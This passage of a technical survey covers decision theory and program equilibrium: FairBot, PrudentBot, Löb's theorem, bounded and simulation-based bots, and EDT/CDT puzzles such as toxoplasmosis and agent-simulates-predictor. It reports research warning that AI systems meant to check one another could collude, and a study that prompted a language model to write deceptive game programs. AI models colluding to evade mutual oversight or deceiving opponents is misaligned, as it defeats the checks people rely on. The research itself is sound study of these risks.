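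A comment on the proposal suggests allowing any true axiom in the definition. An act would then lead to an outcome if some true extension of PA proves the link without ruling out the act. This does not help in the last two rows, because modal UDT takes the ten, or crosses, only at world 0. If the added axiom is false at world 0, it rules out the act, and if it is true there, the act still has the bad outcome.

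## Adding a second agent that can read the first one's code

A world program can call the agent but makes no choices of its own. Replacing it with a second agent turns the problem into a game between programs. Each player submits a program to play the prisoner's dilemma, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. If the programs act on what they can prove about each other, the game is often called modal combat. The payoffs are the same as in the copy's dilemma: each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

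Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the solution concept for this setting, *program equilibrium*, in 2004. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could increase their payoff by switching programs while the other player's program stays the same. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. But the opponent's program reads the new code, so a player who switches programs may also change the opponent's move.

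### Cooperating only with exact copies

The simplest cooperative equilibrium uses a program now called CliqueBot:

```
def CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent == CliqueBot: return "C"
    return "D"
```

Two CliqueBots get 2 each. If one player submits any other program, the CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the idea to R. Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988, Ariel Rubinstein in 1998, and Tennenholtz.

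CliqueBot compares the text of programs rather than their behaviour, so, as Critch points out, adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the two defect against each other. According to LaVictoire and colleagues, Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so even the two original versions would not cooperate. A programmer could add a list of acceptable opponents, but would have to anticipate every one of them.

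Another idea is to run the opponent's program and copy its move. Two programs that both do this call each other forever.

### FairBot

Slepnev proposed searching for a proof instead, in a 2010 post. His program, now called FairBot, cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. If X(Y) means "X cooperates with Y" and FB stands for FairBot, the formula is

FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

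Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate and it seems that neither can go first. Barasz and colleagues give a version of the proof for two separately written FairBots. Let A mean that the first cooperates with the second, and B that the second cooperates with the first.

1. By the definition of FairBot, □B → A and □A → B.
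2. If PA proves "A and B", it proves A and it proves B. By step 1, both A and B are then true. So □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
3. PA can derive step 2 from the two source codes. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B, and both programs find the proofs they need.

The proof doesn't depend on the two programs having the same text. They can be written in different programming languages, and Barasz and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, the programs can even search for proofs in different formal systems.

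The chain of worlds gives the same result. Both FairBots cooperate at world 0, and therefore at every later world.

Barasz and colleagues call a program *unexploitable* if no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates. FairBot has this property as long as PA proves only truths, because it cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates. Two FairBots are therefore in a program equilibrium. Each gets 2, and neither player can gain by switching programs, because getting 3 would require defecting against a FairBot that cooperates.

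### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would pay 3 instead of 2. PrudentBot (PB) avoids this by also checking how its opponent treats DefectBot (DB), which always defects:

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

The second part means that PA, with the added axiom that PA is consistent, proves that X defects against DefectBot. The chain of worlds gives these moves for the program named first:

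| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| PrudentBot against FairBot or itself | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The first two rows show why the axiom is added. FairBot and PrudentBot both cooperate with DefectBot at world 0, where PA is inconsistent, so PA alone cannot prove that they defect against DefectBot. If PrudentBot used PA alone for this check, then from world 1 onwards it would defect against both FairBot and its own copy.

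The final moves give the following payoffs to the program in each row:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot, and no program in the table does better against any of these four opponents.

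Barasz and colleagues prove that a program must check how its opponent treats a third party if it is to cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot. Suppose a program's provability formula mentions only how the opponent treats that program. If PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates too, so the formula gives the same result for both opponents, and the program cooperates with CooperateBot.

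Barasz and colleagues defend taking advantage of CooperateBot, which some readers may consider a fault, with the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could have mutated to make its host much sicker, but it "cooperates" by staying mild. Nobody thinks the person should repay the virus by going out and infecting friends. The example supports defecting against things that cannot respond to what one does, but it gives weaker support for defecting against a CooperateBot that a trusting person has submitted.

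### Why no program is best against every opponent

No program does best against every opponent. For any program X, there is an opponent Y that cooperates with every program except X. X gets at most 1 against Y, while any other program that defects against Y gets 3.

Y singles out X by its code, which makes it unfair in the sense of the previous section. Barasz and colleagues therefore also consider only *modal agents*, whose moves depend on what is provable about the opponent's behaviour towards them and towards simpler modal agents. This excludes CliqueBot and Y, but a modal agent can still penalize X for how it treats a third agent. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets only 1. More generally, if two modal agents behave differently against some modal opponent, then some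 modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other.

Even an opponent that isn't perverse can cause problems. WaitFairBot is a family of FairBots that defect at the first few worlds and only then start looking for proofs of cooperation. FairBot cooperates with such a program at world 0, but the program defects there, so FairBot defects at every later world. When WaitFairBot starts looking for a proof that FairBot cooperates, FairBot's defection has already ruled it out. Barasz and colleagues state that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails in this way against a WaitFairBot that waits long enough.

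They suggest that PrudentBot may be good enough against the opponents it is likely to meet, since TrollBot is unlikely to arise naturally. But they have no formal definition of "naturally", and they list a useful standard of optimality as an open problem.

### What this settles about the copy's dilemma

In the copy's dilemma, the theories disagreed about whether an agent should hold the copy's move fixed. By contrast, it is a theorem that two FairBots cooperate with each other. The theorem doesn't require identical code or any assumption about free will, and both programs can be deterministic.

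Critch uses this case to argue against CDT. Two FairBots can print their moves in separate rooms at the same moment, so that neither move affects the other. Even then, no program can get the payoff of 3 by defecting against a FairBot that cooperates.

A causal theorist can accept the theorem without giving up causal decision theory (CDT). Against FairBot, CDT recommends submitting a program that FairBot can prove will cooperate, just as it recommends committing to one box before Newcomb's predictor makes its forecast. The disagreement remains only over what a running program should output after the opponent has read its code.

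The theorem also does not imply that rational players will cooperate. Two DefectBots are still in equilibrium, because a player who switches to another program gets at most 1 against the other DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate, because their setting assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and possibly very long computations.

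Games with several good outcomes are harder, because the counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between them into a problem of coordination or bargaining without providing a way to solve it. For instance, if two programs must divide a prize and each accepts only a split that provably gives it at least 60%, they cannot both succeed, and Löb's theorem does not determine which should accept less. Barasz and colleagues expect games with three programs to be even harder when any two can agree to split a prize and exclude the third.

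### FairBot with a limit on proof length

Critch's FairBot can run on a real computer because it searches only proofs of up to k characters, and it defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. When it plays against itself, both programs cooperate for large enough k, though most people expect both searches to end without finding a proof. Critch reports that he put this case to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and that every one of them either got the answer wrong at first or gave an invalid argument.

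This follows from Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the proof system can show, for every k, that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then p(k) is provable for every k above some threshold, if f(k) grows fast enough. For a system that can check its own proofs efficiently, f(k) only needs to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

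For FairBot, p(k) is the statement that FairBot cooperates with itself when its limit is k, and f(k) is k. The proof fits within the limit because one argument of fixed length covers all large values of k. Applying it to a particular k only requires writing that number down, which takes about log k digits.

Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs with different limits. Each must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and its limit must grow with the length of the opponent's code. Any two such programs cooperate once their limits are high enough.

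*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) replaces Critch's assumptions about the proof system with a specific system and proves the results in Lean, a program that checks proofs. It confirms that the bounded FairBot cooperates with itself. Language models wrote most of the work's approximately 159,000 lines.

It also settles what happens when FairBot meets its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that its opponent defects. The argument uses symmetry:

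1. Swap "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in a proof. In this system, the result is another valid proof of the same length.
2. The same swap turns FairBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into FairBot. It must therefore also swap their moves, so the two programs always make opposite moves against each other.
3. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. So FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit.

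PrudentBot is harder to bound. To cooperate with its own copy, it has to prove that the copy defects against DefectBot, which means proving that the copy's search fails. If both searches have the limit k, this amounts to proving in about k characters that the system has no contradiction of about that length. Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that settles whether such short proofs exist. If they do exist, the bounded PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with the bounded FairBot; otherwise it defects against both. The unbounded PrudentBot avoids the problem by adding an axiom, but the only equivalent for the bounded version is a higher limit.

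### Simulating the opponent

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that does not use proofs, called the ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

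When two such programs meet, each may simulate the other, which may simulate the first again, and so on. Each level stops with probability ε, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates and the others copy that move, so both players always cooperate. With ε = 0.1, a run needs nine nested simulations on average.

Oesterheld's 2022 note uses payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one player defects. Suppose that an opponent cooperates with probability p. The simulated opponent receives the same input as the real one, so it also cooperates with probability p. With ε = 0.1, the bot therefore cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9p, and the opponent expects

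3 × (0.1 + 0.9p) + (1 − p) = 1.3 + 1.7p.

| Opponent | Bot cooperates | Opponent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 10% of the time | 1.3 |
| Cooperates half the time | 55% of the time | 2.15 |
| Always cooperates | Always | 3 |

Cooperating is the opponent's best reply. For general ε, a defector expects 1 + 3ε, which is at most 3 when ε is at most 2/3. With the copy's-dilemma payoffs used above, the limit is 1/2. Unlike FairBot, this program is slightly exploitable, since it expects 0.9 against DefectBot and could guarantee itself 1 by defecting.

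Oesterheld proves that his program and the original FairBot cooperate with each other. If FairBot can prove that the simulating program cooperates, then FairBot cooperates, and so the simulating program does too. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. PrudentBot requires a small change, because the simulating program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot must accept a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot at least a certain fraction of the time, and with ε = 0.1 that fraction can be at most 90%. CliqueBot still cooperates with none of them.

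Simulation has a practical advantage over proof when the opponent is something like a large neural network. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about such a program's output, but one can still run it. They add that Oesterheld's original design does not work in general for three or more players, and that with two players it reaches only some of the possible equilibria.

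With three players, the simulations may never finish. Suppose each program stops immediately with probability ε = 0.1 and otherwise simulates both of the others. Every run then starts 1.8 further runs on average, so the simulations tend to multiply. The probability s that a run ever finishes satisfies s = 0.1 + 0.9s², and the relevant solution is s = 1/9, so the program would fail to finish about 89% of the time.

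### Which programs last in a population

DefectBot and FairBot both have equilibria, which leaves open which programs would spread if successful ones became more common. Duclaux and colleagues simulated this with eight programs, including the bounded FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot. Mutual cooperation gave each player 2 and mutual defection gave each 0. If only one player defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got −1. The equilibria fell into three groups: full cooperation, full defection, and a mixture in which both players cooperate with probability 11/18.

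Every simulated population ended in full cooperation. Two of the matches depend on the open question about short proofs. The simulations assumed that no such proofs exist, and under the opposite assumption 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation. In most populations, FairBot survived alongside CooperateBot and a version of tit for tat, since all three earn 2 against each other. FairBot has no advantage over CooperateBot once the defectors are gone, but defectors could invade a population of only CooperateBots. These results depend on the choice of programs, but the three groups of equilibria stayed the same in the other libraries that Duclaux and colleagues tried.

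Duclaux and colleagues also varied how much information each program had about its opponent. Each program received a signal, a probability distribution over possible opponents, and cooperated if the total probability of opponents it would cooperate with was high enough. With the required probability set at 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. The exact amount of information needed depends on the kind of signal, and programs that cooperated only when the probability was 100% needed full transparency. Duclaux and colleagues treat this as a warning about AI systems that are meant to check one another, because cooperation between them could be collusion.

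### Language models as programmers

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models read and write the programs. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the class names were hidden and 84.2% when every identifier was scrambled.

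The model Kimi-K2 then wrote programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's current code while playing a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. After each match, the model received the opponent's last program and the results, and wrote a new program. Each pairing had ten runs of ten matches. The model was prompted to maximise its payoff, to do so cooperatively, or to use deception where that helped.

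The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that. They became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's past moves. The deceptive programs did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulated population, the cooperative and the deceptive types were both stable. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff-maximisers took over.

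This is weak evidence about program equilibrium because the prisoner's dilemma was repeated, and tit for tat can sustain cooperation over ten rounds without reading any code. FairBot and Oesterheld's program were designed for the one-shot game, where there are no past moves to respond to. A closer test would have models write programs for that game and check whether programs by different models cooperate.

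## Cases that turn on the agent's beliefs about its own choice

In the toxoplasmosis problem, 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people pet the kitten. These are population figures, but EDT requires the probability that this agent is infected if it pets. That probability depends on how likely the agent itself is to pet when infected and when healthy. Those likelihoods depend on how the agent decides, which is what the calculation was meant to find out.

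The population's figures can be inconsistent with everyone following EDT. If everyone follows EDT and believes the story, they calculate −7 for petting and −2 for abstaining, so they all abstain and the 80% figure is false. Yudkowsky and Soares make this complaint about the smoking lesion, saying that the EDT agent's probability distribution "lies to her". For the distribution to be accurate, she would have to live among people who decide by some other method, and not know that she differs from them. MacDermott and colleagues suggest estimating EDT's probabilities by observing similar agents that face the same decision, but the people in these records differ from her in how they decide. CDT avoids the contradiction because it does not use the petting rates.

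### When the agent pets only by mistake

An infected EDT agent and a healthy one with the same beliefs and desires do the same calculation and get the same answer. Infection can therefore affect petting only by changing what the agent wants, what it believes, how it decides, or whether its body carries out the decision.

For the last of these, suppose the agent follows EDT but occasionally slips and does the opposite of what it decided. The calculation below, which does not come from the literature, illustrates this using the story's payoffs and even prior.

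| Slips | Infected, if it pets | Infected, if it abstains | Value of petting | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely whether or not it is infected | 50% | 50% | −4 | −5 |
| Means to abstain, but pets 8% of the time if infected and 2% if healthy | 80% | 48% | −7 | −4.8 |

When the slip rates are equal, petting is no evidence of infection, so EDT pets. In the other row, the probability that the agent is infected and pets is 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04, and the probability that it is healthy and pets is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. The chance of infection given petting is therefore 0.04 / 0.05, or 80%. The agent abstains, as it intended, so its behaviour matches its beliefs.

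That agent pets only 5% of the time, yet its decision depends on those few cases. Making all the slips a thousand times rarer would leave the value of petting at −7 and move the value of abstaining only to −5. The decision depends on the ratio between the slip rates of infected and uninfected agents. When slips are rare, an agent that means to abstain is right to do so by EDT's standard only if infection makes slips into petting more than 1.5 times as likely. Slips are not part of the story, so EDT's recommendation is left unsettled.

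### The tickle defence

If infection works by changing what the agent wants, Ellery Eells's tickle defence applies. As the earlier calculation showed, EDT then recommends petting to an agent that can feel its own fondness for cats. Eells and Richard Jeffrey generalised the idea to "metatickles", in which the agent's awareness of its own beliefs and desires while deliberating replaces the feeling.

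Whether deliberation has this effect is disputed. Critics modelled deliberation as a process in which the agent's beliefs about its own choice change step by step, and used these models against the defence. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, answers that an adequate account of rational deliberation leads to processes for which the defence works. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, extends Huttegger's framework to problems in which settling on either act makes the other look better, and finds that the framework gives no firm answer under one plausible specification of the tickle. A modeller who relies on the defence therefore has to specify exactly what the agent notices about itself.

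The defence also has a drawback. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the version of EDT that smokes in the lesion problem takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since an agent that already knows its own disposition learns nothing about the box from its act. An evidentialist who wants to pet the kitten and also take one box needs self-knowledge to remove the correlation in the kitten case but not in Newcomb's problem. Neal preserves the correlation in Newcomb's problem by stipulating that nothing the agent knows about itself changes the predictor's accuracy.

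### The case against EDT without the lesion

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the tickle defence handles the lesion problem, and use a blackmail problem to argue against EDT instead. In their example, the agent receives a letter with the same terms as the honest researcher's demand, but about possible termites in the agent's house rather than a scandal. The EDT agent pays in this case too.

This is the strongest reply to the evidentialist, because the agent's beliefs are accurate. The agent pays, the predictor foresees this, and the letter arrives only when the house is sound. The tickle defence doesn't help either, since the agent pays even with perfect self-knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares find only one way to stop the agent from paying, which is to make the agent certain that it won't pay, so that it no longer considers paying. They cite James Joyce's objection that a theory is not the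 correct one if it does well only when somebody else has first identified the best act and convinced the agent that it will choose that act.

Updateless EDT still refuses to pay, just as it refused to pay the researcher. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Abram Demski therefore doubts that blackmail gives any reason to prefer causal reasoning, and looks for a consistent version of the smoking lesion problem that would.

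### Robots that do not know what they want

In Demski's version, a factory builds two kinds of robot in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers gain 10 from smoking, and the others lose 1. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and every robot values its own destruction at −100. Each robot uses its utility function to choose, but the part that holds beliefs cannot access that function or observe the choice being made, which blocks the tickle defence. All robots also smoke at random on rare occasions.

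What smoking reveals depends on how often smoke-lovers choose it:

| Smoke-lovers smoke | Chance that a smoker is a smoke-lover | Smoking, for a smoke-lover | Not smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| As rarely as the others | 50% | −40 | −50 |
| 1.5 times as often | 60% | −50 | −50 |
| Always | Nearly 100% | About −90 | About 0 |

Smoke-lovers would all want to smoke if they smoked only at random, since smoking would then be no evidence, but none would want to if they always smoked. EDT robots therefore settle in between. One reader of the post worked out a formula that puts the balance at a ratio of 1.5 when the two kinds are equally common. The ratio is the same as for the slips above because the payoffs are the kitten payoffs multiplied by ten.

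The robots' beliefs now match their behaviour, but EDT still seems to go wrong. Smoke-lovers almost always give up 10 units by not smoking, although smoking has no effect on whom the hunter destroys. A CDT smoke-lover smokes, because it expects −40 from smoking and −50 from not smoking. Choosing a policy in advance does not help, because the robots have never known their utility functions.

Demski admits that this is a bad way to build a robot, and that the fault may lie in the design rather than in EDT. Another reader traced the fault to a specific mismatch, in which a smoke-lover considers the possibility that it is not a smoke-lover but still values the outcome in that case by a smoke-lover's tastes. The reader then used the same mismatch against CDT. Suppose that smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover that is going to be destroyed and −90 to one that is not, that the other robots always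 lose 100 by smoking, and that not smoking is worth 0 to everyone. A CDT smoke-lover gives itself even odds of destruction, so it values smoking at −40 and refuses. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers would ever choose to smoke, so if it smokes it will be destroyed. It therefore smokes and gets 10.

A third reader argued that CDT's refusal is right for an agent that cannot tell which kind it is. So the robot case is consistent, but it is weak evidence for choosing between the two theories because it can count against either one, depending on the payoffs.

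### Acts with probability zero

The slips and the random smoking are included because EDT cannot condition on an act the agent is certain it will not take. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, an agent that reasons about itself as part of its environment may well learn what it will do.

Yudkowsky and Soares' formula for EDT skips acts of probability zero, so an agent that is already certain what it will do does it. If it is sure that it will take $1 when it could have $100, it takes the $1, which makes its belief true. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Spohn with observing in 1977 that suitably extreme priors can make an EDT agent do anything. In the toxoplasmosis problem without slips, an agent that is certain whether it will pet the kitten acts as it expects to.

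### An unlikely act as evidence of a hardware fault

Yudkowsky and Soares build a counterexample from the reply that no agent should be completely certain of its choice, since a cosmic ray might always disturb its circuits. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it take the option it otherwise wouldn't, and it then needs a $1,000 check-up. Suppose the agent believes it nearly always takes the $1. Given that it takes the $100, a ray has almost certainly hit it, so taking the $100 is worth $100 − $1,000 = −$900. It therefore takes the $1, and its belief is again correct.

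The opposite belief is just as stable. An agent that expects to take the $100 treats taking the $1 as a sign of a fault, values it at −$999, and takes the $100. EDT therefore recommends whichever option the agent already expects to take.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that there is a deeper problem than undefined probabilities. Even when the conditional probability is defined, it reflects whatever could in fact lead the agent to take the act, such as damage to its circuits, and those causes may be irrelevant to what the act would achieve.

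### Remedies

Everitt and colleagues require every act to have positive probability, which makes EDT's values well defined but does not ensure that they are right. Both rows of the table of slips satisfy this requirement, yet they lead to opposite verdicts. The agent that fears cosmic rays also satisfies it.

Forced exploration goes further, because it specifies why the agent sometimes takes an act it would otherwise reject. If the agent pets the kitten only when a random device, independent of everything else in the story, makes it do so, petting is no evidence of infection. But exploration has to be frequent enough to outweigh other causes. Suppose that rays alter one decision in a million, and that an agent that means to take the $1 takes the $100 at random once in a billion decisions. A ray is still the likely explanation for taking the $100, so the expected value of taking it is about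 −$899. If the agent explores once in a thousand decisions, the expected value is about $99, and EDT recommends taking the $100. EDT's recommendation changes when exploration is about nine times as common as rays.

Random exploration can also fail to give every act positive probability when the agent knows more. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* describes an agent that explores at random and receives further information. If the agent ignores this information, it can evaluate every act by conditioning, but it performs worse than it could. If it uses the information, it can infer whether it is exploring this time, and some acts have probability zero again.

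Exploration can change the problem as well. Suppose Newcomb's predictor foresees the agent's intention with 99% accuracy but cannot foresee its random draws. An agent that intends to take one box but randomly takes both will usually find the million there. Two-boxing is worth $991,000 on average and one-boxing $990,000, so EDT recommends two-boxing. A modeller who adds exploration therefore has to say whether the predictor can foresee it.

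The remaining remedy is to stop conditioning on the act and use a separate theory of what would happen if the agent took it. CDT's intervention is defined even for an act of probability zero, and it leaves the chance of a cosmic ray unchanged, so a CDT agent takes the $100. But CDT also has trouble with self-prediction. In Yudkowsky and Soares' version of Death in Damascus, Death foresees everything except a truly random event, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000. A CDT agent that settles on the ratifiable mixture gives staying a probability of 50.05% and values either act at $499,500, although it knows that Death will find it wherever it goes. It would decline to buy a truly random coin for $1, even though following the coin would give it a real 50% chance of survival, because it values doing so at only $499,499 after paying.

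FDT avoids this mistake, but it needs a logical graph, and nobody has a general method for drawing one. Yudkowsky and Soares considered conditioning instead on a statement about the decision procedure's output. That statement is mathematically false for any output the procedure does not produce, and they had no definition of probability conditional on a mathematically false statement. Agents that search for proofs don't need these probabilities, but they can be misled by spurious proofs.

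### Checking a story for this problem

1. Find every probability in the story that links the act to something the act does not cause. Ask whose behaviour it describes.
2. Work out what the theory recommends, then suppose that everyone in the story follows it. If the stated correlation disappears, the story is inconsistent for that theory.
3. Write down how the hidden state influences the act: through desires, beliefs, the method of deciding, or the execution of the decision.
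4. List what the agent can observe about itself before it acts, and recalculate with that information.
5. For each act that the agent would reject, say what could make it take that act anyway, and how likely this is in each hidden state. Vary these probabilities while keeping them small. If the verdict changes, the story has left out something that it needs.
6. Start the agent off nearly certain of each act in turn. If more than one of these beliefs confirms itself, the problem needs a stated prior before EDT can give an answer.

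## Cases that turn on limited computation

An agent can know exactly which program a computer runs and still not know what it will output. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the example of a program that computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. Someone who has not done the calculation is uncertain, but could settle the matter by thinking, without observing anything new. The formal methods above leave out this kind of uncertainty, each at a different point:

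- In a causal graph, the probabilities must obey the laws of probability. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. That fact then follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so an agent that obeys these laws must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.
- In a game, the players work out each other's best moves, however long that takes.
- A learning agent works with hypotheses that it can compute. Vanessa Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that these hypotheses must be simpler than the agent itself, so the agent is too big to fit into any of them.
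- An agent that searches for proofs has a halting oracle, or a length limit that the modeller assumes is high enough.
- GL has no way to limit the length of a proof.

Three cases test what happens when these assumptions fail.

### A predictor weaker than the agent

In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", which Slepnev published in *Example decision theory problem*. The predictor has little computing power and forecasts by reasoning about the agent's code in general terms. The agent has enough power to simulate the predictor and learn the forecast before it chooses.

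In the program below, 1 stands for taking one box and 2 for taking both. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is stronger than PA and proves that PA is sound. The limit M is much larger than N, but easy to write down.

```
def predictor():
    if ZFC proves "agent() == 1" in at most N characters: return 1
    return 2

def world():
    box2 = 1000000 if predictor() == 1 else 0
    return box2 + (1000 if agent() == 2 else 0)

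def agent():
    for payoff in 1001000, 1000000, 1000, 0:
        for act in 1, 2:
            if PA proves "agent() == act implies world() == payoff"
               in at most M characters: return act
    return 2
```

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* shows that such an agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The agent in that post has no length limit, but the argument needs only an M large enough for PA to trace the predictor's whole search:

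1. Suppose the predictor fills the box. PA can prove this by tracing the search, so it proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. It cannot prove that one-boxing pays as much, because the agent would then take one box and get only $1,000,000. So the agent takes both.
2. Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty. PA can prove this too, so it proves that two-boxing pays $1,000. It cannot prove a higher payoff for either act, because the agent would take that act and get less. So the agent takes both.
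3. ZFC can follow steps 1 and 2, because it proves that PA is sound. It therefore has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes, and the predictor leaves the box empty.

In the reverse case, the agent searches short ZFC proofs and the predictor searches long PA proofs. PA can trace the agent's search, and ZFC proves that PA is sound, so ZFC has a short proof that the prediction will match the agent's choice. The agent then proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, and takes one box.

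| Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, up to N | PA, up to M | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| PA, up to M | ZFC, up to N | One box | $1,000,000 |
| ZFC, but N is too small, and the box is full unless it proves two-boxing | PA, up to M | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |

An agent that can compute the forecast treats it as a constant, while one that can prove only that the forecast will match its act treats it as a consequence of the act. The last row shows that the predictor's default also matters, and a reader of Slepnev's post complained that the story does not specify one. *Agent simulates predictor using second-level oracles* gets the results in the first two rows with halting oracles of different strengths, so those results do not depend on counting characters.

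One comment on the proof suggests that two-boxing may be right here, since PA cannot prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The commenter still finds it worrying that PA proves that one-boxing pays nothing. An agent that always takes one box gets $1,000,000, provided N is large enough for ZFC to prove what the agent does.

The problem fails the quick test for fairness, because the forecast depends on what is provable about the agent. A contributor to *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem?* defends the problem as a simplified form of real bargaining. Soares and Fallenstein describe a bargaining game of this kind, which Slepnev also devised. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise both get nothing. A human who knows only that her opponent is a very good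 predictor writes 9. The opponent, a UDT agent, simulates her and writes 1. The human has less predictive power but gets $9 because she has in effect moved first.

### A coin flip replaced by a digit of π

In counterfactual mugging, a predictor flips a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the millionth digit of π replaces the coin, with odd counting as heads and even as tails. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* credits Wei Dai with an equivalent problem. The agent can calculate the digit by the time it is asked to pay, but its programmer has to write the code before anyone can calculate it.

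The coin was an input to the earlier world program, so an updateless agent could compare the program's two runs. The digit is a fixed number that the new program calculates, so there is only one run. The obvious translation keeps the rest of the code: the predictor tells the agent "odd" and sees whether it pays. This gives the agent a third option, shown here with the same starting balance of $100:

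| When told "odd", the agent | Digit is odd | Digit is even | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuses | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Checks, and pays only if the message is false | $100 | $10,100 | $5,100 |

The agent in the last row pays only inside the predictor's simulation, never in reality, so the translation loses the conflict that made the story interesting. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* identifies the underlying difficulty, which is that if the digit is even, it is unclear what the agent would have done after *verifying* that it was odd.

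A modeller can avoid this difficulty by having the predictor act before anyone can calculate the digit. The predictor estimates how likely the agent is to pay if the digit is odd, and scales the reward to that probability. An agent that will refuse after confirming that the digit is odd now forfeits the $10,000, and the choice is again between $5,050 and $100.

A precise statement of the problem has to say which mathematical facts the agent may use when it chooses its policy, because the better policy depends on r, its probability that the digit is odd. Paying is better when 10,000(1 − r) > 100r, or when r is below about 99%. The programmer starts at 50% and should write code that pays. An agent that has calculated the digit and found it odd has r = 1 and would refuse. But if an agent should always go back to a state in which it did not know the answer, it should also pay when the "coin"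 is whether 7 is odd.

### A twin or predictor that is only similar

Most real predictors do not have the agent's code. If a predictor reads a human face, the world program contains no second call to the agent for a proof to link to the first. The same is true of two people who think alike but not identically. Soares and Fallenstein consider an AI agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict its move with 90% accuracy. If they cooperate exactly when they expect the agent to, the agent's expected payoff is 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

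Those values assume that the forecast would change with the agent's reasoning, which the accuracy figure alone does not show. As an example that is not from the literature, suppose two face readers are each right about 70% of one-boxers and 70% of two-boxers in Newcomb's problem. One detects the conclusion of the person's reasoning 40% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, so her accuracy is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The other looks only for an inherited trait that 70% of one-boxers and 30% of two-boxers have.

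| Reader | EDT's values: one box / both | Gain from reasoning that ends in one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
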